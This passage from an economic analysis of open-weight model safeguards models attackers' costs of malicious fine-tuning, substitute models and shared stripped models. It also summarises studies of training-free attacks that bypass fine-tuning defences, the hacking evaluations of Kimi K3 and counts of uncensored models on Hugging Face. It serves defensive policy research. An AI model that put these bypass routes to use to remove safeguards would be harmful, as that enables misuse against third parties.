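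Their example of the attacker's response uses *v* = 0.75, *L* = *G* = 10, *c* = 1 and the first Gordon–Loeb family with α = β = 1, so the success rate per attempt is 0.75 ÷ (*z* + 1). The table gives the results for this example and adds the developer's total cost at prices of 1 and 1.4 per unit of defence.

| Units of defence | Success rate per attempt | Attacker's attempts | Chance of a breach | Total cost at 1 per unit | Total cost at 1.4 per unit |
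|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.90 | 93% | 9.28 | 9.28 |
| 0.4 | 54% | 2.66 | 87% | 9.10 | **9.26** |
| 1 | 38% | 3.29 | 79% | 8.87 | 9.27 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.67 | 65% | 8.52 | 9.32 |
| 4 | 15% | 2.99 | 38% | 7.85 | 9.45 |
| 6 | 11% | 1.10 | 12% | 7.18 | 9.58 |
| 6.88 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | **6.88** | 9.63 |

At a price of 1 per unit, the total cost keeps falling until defence reaches the threshold, so the developer should buy 6.88 units and deter the attacker completely. This spending is 74% of the developer's expected loss with no extra defence, twice Gordon and Loeb's ceiling. At a price of 1.4, the best choice is only 0.4 units, which cost 0.56.

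A developer who used Gordon and Loeb's formula at a price of 1 would buy 1.74 units of defence and expect a total cost of 4.48. The attacker would respond with more attempts, and the actual total cost would be 8.61. Partial defence does poorly in this model because the extra attempts undo much of its effect. Two units of defence would reduce the chance of a breach from 93% to 42% if the attacker kept to the original 1.90 attempts, but only to 65% with the extra attempts.

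The best amount of defence is so sensitive to price because each unit is worth nearly the same as the next. Expected loss falls by 1.56 per unit at first and by 1.33 per unit just before the threshold. If defence costs less than 1.33 per unit, it is worth buying all the way up to the threshold, and if it costs more than 1.56, none is worth buying. Between those prices, a small rise can cut the best amount sharply, as when a rise from 1.33 to 1.35 cuts it from 6.9 units to 1.3.

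With other breach functions, the optimal spending jumps. In an earlier version of the paper, *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Ebel and Mitra used the second Gordon–Loeb family, with *L* and *G* set at $100,000 and *c* at $10,000. By their formulas, a developer should spend about $90,000 on full deterrence when the initial vulnerability is 0.79, but nothing once it reaches about 0.80.

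Near such a switch, the developer's total cost barely changes but the amount of misuse changes greatly. At a price of 1.4, full deterrence costs the developer only 4% more than the best partial defence (9.63 against 9.26) but cuts the chance of a breach from 87% to zero. The choice depends on the ratio of *L* to *d*, so a developer who valued the harm at 10.5 instead of 10 would choose full deterrence. A developer who ignores even a twentieth of the harm to outsiders can therefore end up with almost no defence when full deterrence was the better choice.

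### Translating the model to fine-tuning

Each symbol has a counterpart in malicious fine-tuning.

| Symbol | Meaning in the model | Counterpart in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Success rate per attempt before extra defence | Chance that one run on a model with ordinary refusal training produces a harmful and capable model |
| *z* and *d* | Units of defence and the price of each | Filtering, simulated attacks and other safeguards, priced to include lost usefulness |
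| *s* | Success rate per attempt after extra defence | The same chance for the model as released |
| *y* | Number of attempts | Training runs with different settings, data or methods |
| *c* | Cost of an attempt | Chip time, plus the labour of setting up a run and checking the result |
| *G* | Attacker's gain | What the harmful model is worth beyond the attacker's next-best option |
| *L* | Defender's loss | Harm from misuse, as far as the developer counts it |

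The biggest difference from an ordinary break-in is how small *c* can be. Even the longest attack that Feng and colleagues measured cost less than $4. If an attacker pays $4 per run and would gain $10,000 from success, a safeguard deters them only if fewer than about one run in 2,500 succeeds. Existing safeguards fall far short of that, since 40 settings per attack were enough to break every model in TamperBench. If only one setting in 40 works and the attacker picks at random, the safeguard deters only people who value the harmful model at less than about $160.

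Data and skilled labour deter attackers more effectively because attackers must pay for much of them before the first run. Ebel and Mitra leave out such fixed costs, although they note that real attacks may involve large ones. Suppose the attacker in the worked example has to pay 3 before the first attempt. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the expected profit from the attempts is more than 3, and 1.9 units of defence are enough to prevent that. The defence needed to deter the attacker therefore falls from 6.9 units to 1.9, and at that point the attacker drops from about 3.7 attempts straight to none.

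Data filtering is a more promising deterrent than its cost in chip-hours suggests, because data and labour made up nearly all of the earlier $47,020 estimate for a first attack. However, an attacker who can download the data from someone else avoids much of that fixed cost.

### Stopping after the first success

Ebel and Mitra's attacker chooses the number of attempts in advance and pays for all of them. A fine-tuner, however, can test the model after each run and stop once it works. If attempts are independent, the expected cost of reaching a success is *c*/*s*. The attacker should keep going until a run succeeds if this cost is less than *G*, and should never start if it is more.

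Partial defence then raises this attacker's costs but does not reduce misuse, because the attack still succeeds. The developer has only two sensible choices, full deterrence or no extra defence. In the worked example, the expected cost of a success reaches the attacker's gain of 10 at 6.5 units of defence. Deterrence costs 6.5 at a price of 1 per unit and 9.1 at a price of 1.4. Both are less than the certain loss of 10, so deterrence is the better choice even at the price where Ebel and Mitra's model recommends only 0.4 units.

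For this attacker, the decision depends on how much the developer must spend to raise the attacker's costs by $1. Willemson pointed out that Gordon and Loeb's model does not show this rate. The earlier estimate for TAR gives one possible figure, $96. At that rate, deterring an attacker who would gain $10,000 is worthwhile only if the developer values the expected harm at more than $960,000. Such a gap between harm and gain is plausible for a biological attack, but much less so for petty fraud, where the criminal's gain is a large part of the victim's loss.

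### Attempts that succeed or fail together

The assumption that attempts are independent is only partly true of fine-tuning. Some of the variation between runs is close to chance. Where the outcome depends on the order of the training data, as it did in the longer attacks on TAR, an attacker can reshuffle the data and try again. But other failures share a cause that repetition doesn't remove. If a safeguard works because neither the model nor the attacker's data contains some necessary knowledge, every run of ordinary fine-tuning will fail for that reason.

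Suppose the first attempt has a 25% chance of success. If attempts are independent, ten of them have a 94% chance of at least one success. But if the 25% is the chance that the safeguard has a weakness the attacker knows how to exploit, then either every attempt succeeds or none does, and ten attempts still have a 25% chance. Since trying again would gain the attacker nothing, they would stop after one attempt, and partial defence would work well, as it does in Gordon and Loeb's model.

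The table applies these assumptions to the worked example. For a given level of defence, the first attempt has the same chance of success in every row.

| Attacker's attempts | Best defence at 1 per unit | Total cost | Best defence at 1.4 per unit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, number fixed in advance (Ebel and Mitra) | 6.9 units | 6.9 | 0.4 units | 9.3 |
| Independent, stopping at the first success | 6.5 units | 6.5 | 6.5 units | 9.1 |
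| All succeed or all fail | 1.7 units | 4.5 | 1.3 units | 5.1 |

The right amount of defence therefore depends heavily on whether a safeguard fails at random or only against a particular method, which most tests of safeguards don't report. A success rate averaged over many attacks can't distinguish the two. Researchers could separate them by repeating each attack with several random seeds and reporting how much results vary between methods and how much they vary within each method.

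Real attackers probably fall between these extremes and also learn from their failures. A failed run shows them which learning rate was too high, so the next run is more likely to succeed. This makes persistence more rewarding and partial defence less useful.

A fine-tuner who removes a model's safeguards can also reuse the working copy, whereas a burglar has to break in again each time. If the attacker uses the copy for ten crimes, each worth 10, then *G* is 100. The threshold falls from 9.5% to 1%, and the cost of deterrence rises from 6.9 units to 74. The harm *L* may grow just as much, in which case full deterrence is still the better choice in this example.

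### Attackers who don't seek profit

*G* is the most an attacker would give up for a working harmful model, whether the reward is money, revenge or a reputation among people who publish uncensored models. The calculation of profit therefore also applies to terrorists and vandals, who don't attack for money. A group that could spend the same months building a conventional bomb still has to decide whether fine-tuning is a better use of its time.

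The model fails for an attacker who will spend their whole budget whatever the odds. In the worked example, an attacker who always spends 5 makes five attempts, and still has a 39% chance of success at the threshold that deters a profit-seeking attacker. Further defence lowers that chance by making each attempt more likely to fail, but there is no threshold at which it suddenly drops to zero. How much defence is enough therefore depends on the attacker's budget instead of their potential gain.

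### When the attacker misjudges the odds

Ebel and Mitra also assume that the attacker knows *s* and calculates correctly. Quantal response models drop this assumption. The attacker is more likely to choose options with higher payoffs, but sometimes makes mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If attacking has an expected payoff of *V* and staying away a payoff of zero, the probability of an attack is

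1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ*V*))

where λ measures how accurately the attacker chooses. At λ = 0 the attacker flips a coin, and as λ grows the behaviour approaches a perfect best response.

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) estimated λ from an online game. Three of eight gates were guarded, and participants saw the probability that each gate had a guard and the points they would win or lose there. Each point was worth one cent. The best fit was λ = 0.55. The table compares an attacker with this λ to a much more accurate one.

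| Attacker's expected payoff | Probability of attack, λ = 0.55 | Probability of attack, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 100% |
| 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 37% | 1% |
| −4 | 10% | 0% |

The probability of an attack now falls gradually as defence increases, rather than all at once at a threshold. With λ at 0.55, an attacker who expects to break even attacks half the time. To reduce that probability to 10%, the developer has to give the attacker an expected loss of 4 points, which is 40% of the gain in the worked example.

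At least 80 people played each version of the game in the experiments. Guard schedules based on quantal response, which allows for attackers' mistakes, did significantly better than schedules designed for a perfectly rational attacker in six of the seven sets of payoffs. In one set, two rival methods left a gate almost unguarded because it offered attackers a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10. About 10% of participants chose it anyway, and the defender lost heavily each time.

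Such errors can change how much defence is worth buying. The following illustration again uses the attacker who keeps trying until a run succeeds, and a defence cost of 1 per unit. It assumes that someone who attacks by mistake is just as persistent.

| Attacker's accuracy | Best defence | Probability of attack | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 6.5 units | 0% | 6.5 |
| λ = 2 | 7.7 units | 4% | 8.1 |
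| λ = 0.55 | None | 99% | 9.9 |

When the attacker makes moderate errors, the developer's best choice is to defend above the threshold, as a safety margin. With larger errors, deterrence becomes too unreliable to be worthwhile. Against the least accurate attacker, the best deterrent is 8.7 units, which would still leave a 16% chance of attack and bring the total cost to 10.4. At a price of 0.9 per unit, deterrence is worthwhile again, at 8.9 units. Under quantal response, the attacker's behaviour no longer changes abruptly at the threshold, but the developer's best choice can still jump.

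The value of 0.55 is a weak guide to how malicious fine-tuners behave. Yang and colleagues' participants played for cents and had to attack one of the gates, so the experiment measured how well people choose between targets and gives little evidence about whether they would attack at all. The value also depends on the units of payoff, and applying it here treats a gain of 10 points in a game as equal to the whole value of a harmful model. People about to spend $47,000 and several weeks would probably calculate more carefully than people playing for a cent a point. They would also know less about their odds, since the game displayed the exact probabilities, which are not available for a released model.

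The developer can also miscalculate. Yang and colleagues include errors only on the attacker's side, reasoning that the defender can compute the best strategy with software. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) applies the same formula to the defender, who is more likely to choose investment plans with lower expected losses but does not always find the best one. That seems closer to a model developer's position, because the developer still has to guess *G* even if software can solve the equations. In the worked example with defence at 1.4 per unit, a 5% error in *L* is enough to lead the developer to choose the wrong kind of defence.

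## When attackers can choose another route

An attacker who gives up on one model may use another. In the calculations so far, the attacker could only attack this model or stay away, so every abandoned attack counted as misuse prevented. Patrol planners face a similar problem, because a guard at one airport terminal can send an attacker to the next. They use a Stackelberg security game, which is a version of the Stackelberg game with several targets.

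### One guard and three targets

*Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes a defender with too few guards to cover all its targets. The attacker watches long enough to learn how often each target is guarded, then strikes one. Each player's payoff depends only on which target the attacker strikes and whether it is guarded at the time.

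This assumption makes large problems manageable. There are 17 trillion ways to assign ten guards to 100 targets, but the defender only has to choose 100 probabilities, one for each target. The probability that a guard is at a target is its coverage. If the coverage is *c*, the attacker can expect

*c* × (payoff with a guard) + (1 − *c*) × (payoff without one)

The attack set contains every target where this expected payoff is highest. If several targets tie, the attacker strikes the one that is best for the defender, following the strong Stackelberg rule from earlier.

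The following example has one guard and uses illustrative payoffs.

| Target | Attacker, no guard | Attacker, guard | Defender, no guard | Defender, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | −10 | −20 | 0 |
| B | 20 | −20 | −16 | 0 |
| C | 10 | −10 | −8 | 0 |

Without a guard, the attacker strikes A and the defender loses 20. If the guard always stands at A, the attacker strikes B and the defender loses 16. Kiekintveld and colleagues' method, ORIGAMI, does better by adding coverage so that the targets in the attack set stay equally attractive. Lowering a target's expected payoff to *x* takes coverage of

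(payoff without a guard − *x*) ÷ (payoff without a guard − payoff with one)

1. At first the attack set contains only A, which is worth 30 to the attacker. Coverage of 25% lowers this to 20, level with B.
2. The method then covers A and B together until both are worth 10, level with C. This takes 50% coverage at A and 25% at B.
3. A quarter of the guard's time is left. The method divides it so that all three payoffs fall together, ending with coverage of 56.25% at A, 31.25% at B and 12.5% at C. Each target is now worth 7.5 to the attacker.

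Under the tie-breaking rule, the attacker strikes C, and the defender loses 7 on average. Moving a little coverage from C to the other two targets would give almost the same result without the rule. If the guard's time had been divided equally, the defender would have lost 13.3 on average, because A would still have been the attacker's best target.

ORIGAMI stops when the defender runs out of guards, as here, or when one target has full coverage. In the second case, the defender can't make that target any less attractive, so covering the others more heavily would only send the attacker there. The model assumes that the attacker must attack one of the targets. If the attacker can instead choose not to attack, for a payoff of 0, an average of 1.75 guards is enough to reduce the attacker's expected payoff to 0 at all three targets.

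Kiekintveld and colleagues also show that extra coverage outside the attack set changes neither player's payoff. For example, if one guard always stands at A, adding a second at C achieves nothing, because the attacker will attack B either way.

### A guard the attacker can see

Random defences work badly for downloadable weights because the attacker can see which defence was drawn. In the patrol example, an attacker who could see where the guard was would strike B whenever the guard was at A, and A otherwise. The defender would then lose 17.75 on average, which is worse than leaving the guard at A permanently.

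A fine-tuner may not be able to recognise the chosen safeguards by reading the weights, but can try an attack on a private copy and see whether it works. Failure is also much less serious than in a patrol game, where a terrorist who meets a guard may go to prison. A fine-tuner whose run fails loses a few dollars and starts again from the same file. Publishing several versions with different safeguards would not help, because attackers could download them all and keep the weakest.

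### Several types of attacker

The example has a single attacker whose payoffs the defender knows. Conitzer and Sandholm studied the more general problem in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006). They proved that a leader facing one type of follower can find its best randomised commitment efficiently. For each possible follower response, the leader finds the best commitment that would induce it, then picks the best of these.

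The leader may not know which of several types of attacker it faces, and each type may respond differently. Ten types with four options each have about a million possible combinations of responses, and every extra type multiplies that number by four. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this version of the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids such rapid growth in every case.

A leader that cannot randomise has an easier task because it can check its options one at a time. A developer comparing 20 sets of safeguards against those ten types would need to work out only 800 attacker payoffs. Estimating the payoffs is therefore harder for a model developer than doing the computation. Kim and colleagues list payoff estimation as a key challenge even in auditing training data, a narrower use of security games.

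### Routes as targets

For someone who wants a harmful model, the "targets" are the routes to getting one. The costs below come from earlier estimates and cover only computing unless otherwise stated.

| Route | Approximate cost | Who can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning this model | Under $4 to remove ordinary refusals; $47,020, including data and labour, for a first attempt to restore filtered knowledge | Its developer |
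| Using this model without fine-tuning | No training cost | Its developer |
| Taking another open model | No removal cost if an uncensored version is available | The other model's developer, before release |
| Training a model | $1,000 to $5,120 to teach a raw model to follow instructions; $4.2 million for one like gpt-oss-120b | Mostly outside any one developer's control |

A developer defends a route by making it more expensive. If route *i* gives the attacker a model worth *G*ᵢ at a cost of *C*ᵢ, the attacker picks the route with the highest *G*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ, or stays away if every route would lose money. Suppose for now that all routes lead to equally useful models. If the defended route costs *C* and the cheapest substitute costs *S*, an attacker who goes ahead pays

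min(*C*, *S*)

As long as the cost of the defended route, *C*, is below the price of the cheapest substitute, *S*, every dollar the developer adds to *C* costs the attacker a dollar. Once *C* passes *S*, the attacker switches to the substitute, and further increases in *C* don't raise the attacker's cost. A safeguard therefore can't cost an attacker more than *S*.

Suppose a developer raises the cost of fine-tuning its model from $200 to $20,000, while an equally good substitute costs $1,000.

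| Value of a harmful model to the attacker | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Below $200 | Stays away | Stays away |
| $200 to $1,000 | Fine-tunes this model for $200 | Stays away |
| Above $1,000 | Fine-tunes this model for $200 | Uses the substitute for $1,000 |

The route now costs $19,800 more, but attackers in the last row pay only $800 more. The developer would have spent $1.9 million at the earlier rate of $96 in simulated attacks per dollar added to the attacker's cost. Spending $76,800 to match the substitute's price would have had almost the same effect on misuse. A developer who monitors only its own model could easily miss this, because misuse of that model would fall to zero even though some of the misuse had only moved elsewhere.

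ORIGAMI also suggests the order in which a developer should defend the routes through its own model. Suppose an attacker can misuse the model without fine-tuning for $50, fine-tune it for $200 or use another model for $1,000. The developer should raise the cost of the first route to $200, then raise the cost of both routes together to $1,000, and then stop. Spending on fine-tuning defences first would achieve nothing, because the attacker would still use the $50 route.

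The ceiling is already close to zero for ordinary refusals, because anyone can download an uncensored version of an existing open model. For filtered knowledge, the ceiling depends on whether an unfiltered model of similar quality is available. If one is, an attacker can use it and avoid the $47,020 cost of restoring the knowledge.

### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

Developers have built many safeguards specifically to resist fine-tuning, which leaves the same models open to other attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two cheap, well-known, training-free attacks on models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, protected by TAR or SEAM. In most tests, the protected models answered fewer than 10% of harmful requests before the attacks. Afterwards they answered between 16% and 96%.

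On one standard set of harmful requests, the attacks raised the share that an 8-billion-weight Llama model answered from 2% to 73% when it was defended with SEAM, but only from 5% to 28% when it was defended with TAR. However, TAR had lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM had lowered it only to 63.0%. The stronger of the two attacks changed the defended models' scores by no more than 1.5 points, so it left the attacker with a model about as capable as the one the developer had released.

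Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack succeeded, which makes the attack look stronger than a single attempt would. But when they picked ten variants in advance, using separate test requests, those ten achieved 85% of the full success rate on average. They also trained TAR with only 4 to 16 simulated attack steps, fewer than the 64 its designers used, and trained it to preserve refusals rather than block knowledge. The results therefore provide little evidence about TAR as a defence of filtered biology.

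They then developed a remedy called ART, which simulates an attack that doesn't use fine-tuning while the developer trains the model. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the 8-billion-weight model answered after each type of attack. The last column gives the higher of the two figures, since an attacker can choose either route.

| Defence | After fine-tuning | Without fine-tuning | Attacker's better route |
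|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 | 76.8 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |

TAR reduced the success rate of fine-tuning by 26 percentage points, but the success rate of the attacker's better route fell by only 16. ART reduced the success rate of the attack without fine-tuning by 34 points, after which fine-tuning became the better route. Using both defences worked best, although the model still answered two-thirds of the harmful requests. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers trained each defence. In the main experiment, TAR held the attack without fine-tuning to a 26% success rate on the same requests, compared with 83% here.

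*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports similar weaknesses in three other open models with up to 9 billion weights. One of them, SafeLM, had safety built in from pre-training. The paper argues that before releasing a model, developers should test all the ways of tampering with it, including those that leave the weights unchanged.

Removing dangerous knowledge can protect against both kinds of attack, because disabling refusals doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks. Kiekintveld and colleagues also allow one defence to cover two targets, with each air marshal covering two flights in a single assignment. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection will probably require removing harmful knowledge. Even then, the attacker can put the relevant documents in the prompt or use another model.

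### Kimi K3

Attackers may not need to remove safeguards from some substitute models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and later published its weights (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). Before the weights came out, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested its hacking ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations, so the testers did not need to remove them for those tasks.

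Such a model still costs money to run. Kimi K3's successor has about 3 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they would take up 1,500 gigabytes, which would require the memory of 19 H100 chips. Running those chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost $38 an hour. That is a significant expense for a hobbyist, but the attacker doesn't need the skill or data that removing a safeguard would take.

In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes conclude that the model can attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself once someone gives it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and contained a deliberately included attack path.

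The institutes also compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June, and with the leading US models. Two of the measures come from ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The US average on that test comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
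|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Vulnerabilities that let the model run any code it chose | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes call these results preliminary. They also switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so an ordinary customer could not easily get the same help.

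Kimi K3 reduced how much other developers' safeguards can do to stop people who want help with hacking, because those people can use Kimi K3 instead. If another open model is no better at hacking than Kimi K3, making its refusals harder to remove will do little to stop them. The evaluation tested only hacking, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of biological weapons.

### When the substitute is weaker

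The obvious objection is that substitutes are rarely equally good. If the defended model is worth *G*₁ to the attacker and the substitute *G*₂, the attacker prefers the defended model as long as

*C* ≤ *S* + (*G*₁ − *G*₂)

The ceiling is therefore the price of the substitute plus the extra value of the better model. If the defended model is worth $50,000 to an attacker and a $1,000 substitute is worth $10,000, the ceiling is $41,000. Raising the removal cost from $200 to $20,000 would cost this attacker another $19,800, but the attacker would still choose the defended model. Above $41,000, the attacker would switch to the substitute and make a profit of $9,000, down from $49,800 when removal cost $200. Misuse would continue, but with a weaker model that would probably do less harm.

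How much more a leading US model is worth to an attacker than Kimi K3 depends on the crime. Both might write equally convincing fraudulent emails, in which case the US model is worth nothing extra. But an attacker who needs to exploit a flaw in Chrome to run code would value the US model's ability highly, because Kimi K3 failed at this in all 41 tests.

Strong safeguards are therefore most useful on an open model that is clearly better than its rivals at something dangerous. They become less useful as competitors catch up, which can happen quickly. Hossain and colleagues estimate that even the gap between open and closed models is only several months.

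### More than one developer

When two developers offer similar models, neither can deter an attacker alone. Suppose heavy safeguards reduce a developer's payoff by 3 units and an attack does 10 units of harm. The attacker uses whichever model has light safeguards, chooses at random if both do, and doesn't attack if neither does. The table shows one developer's payoff when it counts all the harm and when it counts only the harm done with its own model.

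| Developer's choice | All harm, other heavy | All harm, other light | Own model only, other heavy | Own model only, other light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy safeguards | −3 | −13 | −3 | −3 |
| Light safeguards | −10 | −10 | −10 | −5 |

A developer that counts all the harm should match the other developer's level of safeguards. If both choose light safeguards, neither gains by switching alone, although both would be better off if they switched together. An agreement could help, especially since each developer can test the other's released weights.

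A developer that counts only misuse of its own model chooses heavy safeguards whatever the other developer does, because it is satisfied if the attacker moves to a rival. If both developers think this way, they deter the attack. But if a third developer offered a similar model with light safeguards, the attacker could use that model instead. The first two would then reduce misuse of their own models without reducing total misuse.

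Developers would also need to know how hard other models are to corrupt. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported simulating malicious fine-tuning before release. Without such tests of other models, a developer can't tell whether its own safeguards are above the ceiling.

Moonshot has since considered other models when setting limits on its own. In October 2026 it announced that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the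 "absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot's rule makes sense if attackers can already use the most capable models, but the leading US models are closed and their public versions have safeguards. Kimi K3 was well below the frontier, yet it was better at hacking than the previous best open model. The rule would have allowed its release even though it gave attackers a better option. A stricter rule would compare a new model with the best one that attackers can already use for the same purpose.

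The curbs on K3.1 Pro also can't remove the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded, so they reduce misuse only to the extent that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have been more useful to attackers than K3. They may also make it harder for organisations to secure their own software, since Moonshot itself argues that open models help them find and fix weaknesses.

Governments can coordinate developers by imposing the same rules on all of them. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. If such rules covered open weights, they could stop one Chinese developer from undermining another's safeguards. But attackers could still use models from other countries.

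## Attackers with different budgets, shared models and falling costs

A released model faces everyone who might want to misuse it, and each of them gives up at a different price. If *N* people would misuse the model, each doing expected harm *h*, and removing the safeguards costs *C*, then

misuse = *N* × *h* × Pr(budget ≥ *C*)

An attacker's budget is the money they have or the value they place on a harmful model, whichever is lower. Raising *C* by a dollar stops only the attackers whose budgets lie between the old *C* and the new one. The marginal value of defence is therefore *N* × *h* × *f*(*C*), where *f*(*C*) is the share of attackers per dollar of budget at *C*.

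### The same increase at three starting points

Suppose a model has 1,000 potential attackers. Of these, 700 would spend $500, 250 would spend $5,000, 40 would spend $50,000 and 10 would spend $1 million. Each would do $10,000 of harm. The table shows what happens when the developer adds $1,000 to the removal cost. All the figures are illustrative.

| Removal cost before | Removal cost after | Attackers before | Attackers after | Harm prevented |
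|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $1,004 | 1,000 | 300 | $7 million |
| $49,500 | $50,500 | 50 | 10 | $400,000 |
| $10,000 | $11,000 | 50 | 50 | $0 |

At the earlier rate, a developer spends $96 on simulated attacks for each dollar it adds to the removal cost, so each $1,000 increase costs it $96,000. A developer whose safeguards already cost $10,000 to remove would have to spend $3.84 million to raise that cost above $50,000, and would prevent only $400,000 of harm.

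Real budgets are probably spread more smoothly. Suppose instead that 10,000 attackers are all willing to spend at least $10, and that the number willing to pay halves each time the cost doubles.

| Rise in removal cost | Attackers stopped | Harm prevented | Developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 to $100 | 9,000 | $90 million | $8,640 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 900 | $9 million | $86,400 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 90 | $900,000 | $864,000 |
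| $10,000 to $100,000 | 9 | $90,000 | $8.64 million |

Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and prevents a tenth of the harm. Adding another dollar stops being worthwhile at about $3,200.

Nobody has measured how attackers' budgets are distributed. RAND's five levels describe what each kind of attacker can spend, not how many attackers of each kind exist. The assumption that all attackers do equal harm is also doubtful, since people with more money can usually do more damage. None of the three increases would stop the ten richest attackers in the first example. If each of them did $10 million of harm, they would do $100 million in total, compared with $9.9 million for the other 990.

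### What one upload does

So far every attacker has had to pay the removal cost. But someone who succeeds can upload the altered model, and then everyone else pays only to download and run it.

Take the 10,000 attackers again, with the removal cost at $1,000, so that 1% of them can pay. If 5% of those would publish the result, the chance that a given attacker is both able and willing is 0.0005. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

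1 − (1 − 0.0005)^10,000 ≈ 99%

Doubling the removal cost halves the number of attackers who can afford it but lowers this chance only to about 92%. The next table extends the example, assuming that a shared copy is free and everyone uses it.

| Removal cost | Attackers able to pay | Chance that one publishes | Expected attackers with a harmful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 99% | 9,930 |
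| $2,000 | 50 | 92% | 9,180 |
| $5,000 | 20 | 63% | 6,330 |
| $10,000 | 10 | 39% | 3,940 |
| $50,000 | 2 | 10% | 950 |

Sharing changes which increases in the attacker's cost are worth paying for. If attackers don't share models, raising the cost from $10 to $1,000 stops 9,900 of them, and going from $5,000 to $10,000 stops only ten more. If they do share, the first increase stops about 70 and the second about 2,400. A moderate safeguard then achieves very little, while a strong one can be worth far more than the simple formula suggests, because it may prevent the upload.

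The 5% is a guess, and it may change with the cost. Someone who has spent $10,000 might prefer selling access to giving the model away. But many people who publish stripped models have no harmful plans of their own, so they aren't counted in *N*. A few hundred enthusiasts who strip models for fun or reputation would make publication almost certain at any cost they can afford.

### Best shots and weakest links

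In a 1983 paper on public goods, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two ways in which individual efforts can combine. One is the weakest-link problem: if each landowner on an island builds a section of the sea wall, the lowest section determines whether the island floods. The other is the best-shot problem: if several batteries fire at one incoming missile, one hit is enough, so only the best shot counts. Hal Varian later applied both rules to the reliability of computer systems. In his best-shot case, the person with the most to gain relative to their costs does all the work, and the others free-ride.

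Removing an open model's safeguards is a best-shot problem, which favours attackers. Total misuse depends on the one attacker whose cost of removal is lowest relative to what they gain from publishing the result, and the average attacker's skill hardly matters. Developers with interchangeable models face a weakest-link problem, which also favours attackers because they can pick whichever model is easiest to corrupt.

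### Counting the stripped models

Public repositories show a similar division of labour. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with deliberately removed safeguards, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had turned these into 8,164 compressed copies, many of which run on an ordinary computer. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals. Of these, 61% published only one, and only 24% also repackaged models. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals.

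A change in tools gives a rough test of how many people had fallen just short of the effort needed to remove a model's refusals. Until November 2025, the job took some knowledge of the model's internals. A free program then reduced it to a single command. Output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. In the terms of the formula, a fall in the cost of skilled labour brought in hundreds of people who had previously had slightly too little time and patience.

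Use of the models followed a different pattern. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a stripped model. People were creating about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, before the new program appeared, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command. One family of stripped models powers 30% of the applications. This is what the best-shot rule would predict, because once a good stripped model is easy to install, hundreds more add little.

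Takedowns may not remove these models from circulation, even though three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs report that copies persist elsewhere. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a third of the uncensored models it identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

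Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models, far more than 10a Labs' count of originals, but about three-quarters of them were compressed copies. The total also includes raw models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which alone had nearly 20 million downloads. Lin and colleagues could attribute 1,620 models to training on uncensored data and 548 to direct removal of the refusal signal. In a test, 84 uncensored models answered 69% of harmful prompts, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models.

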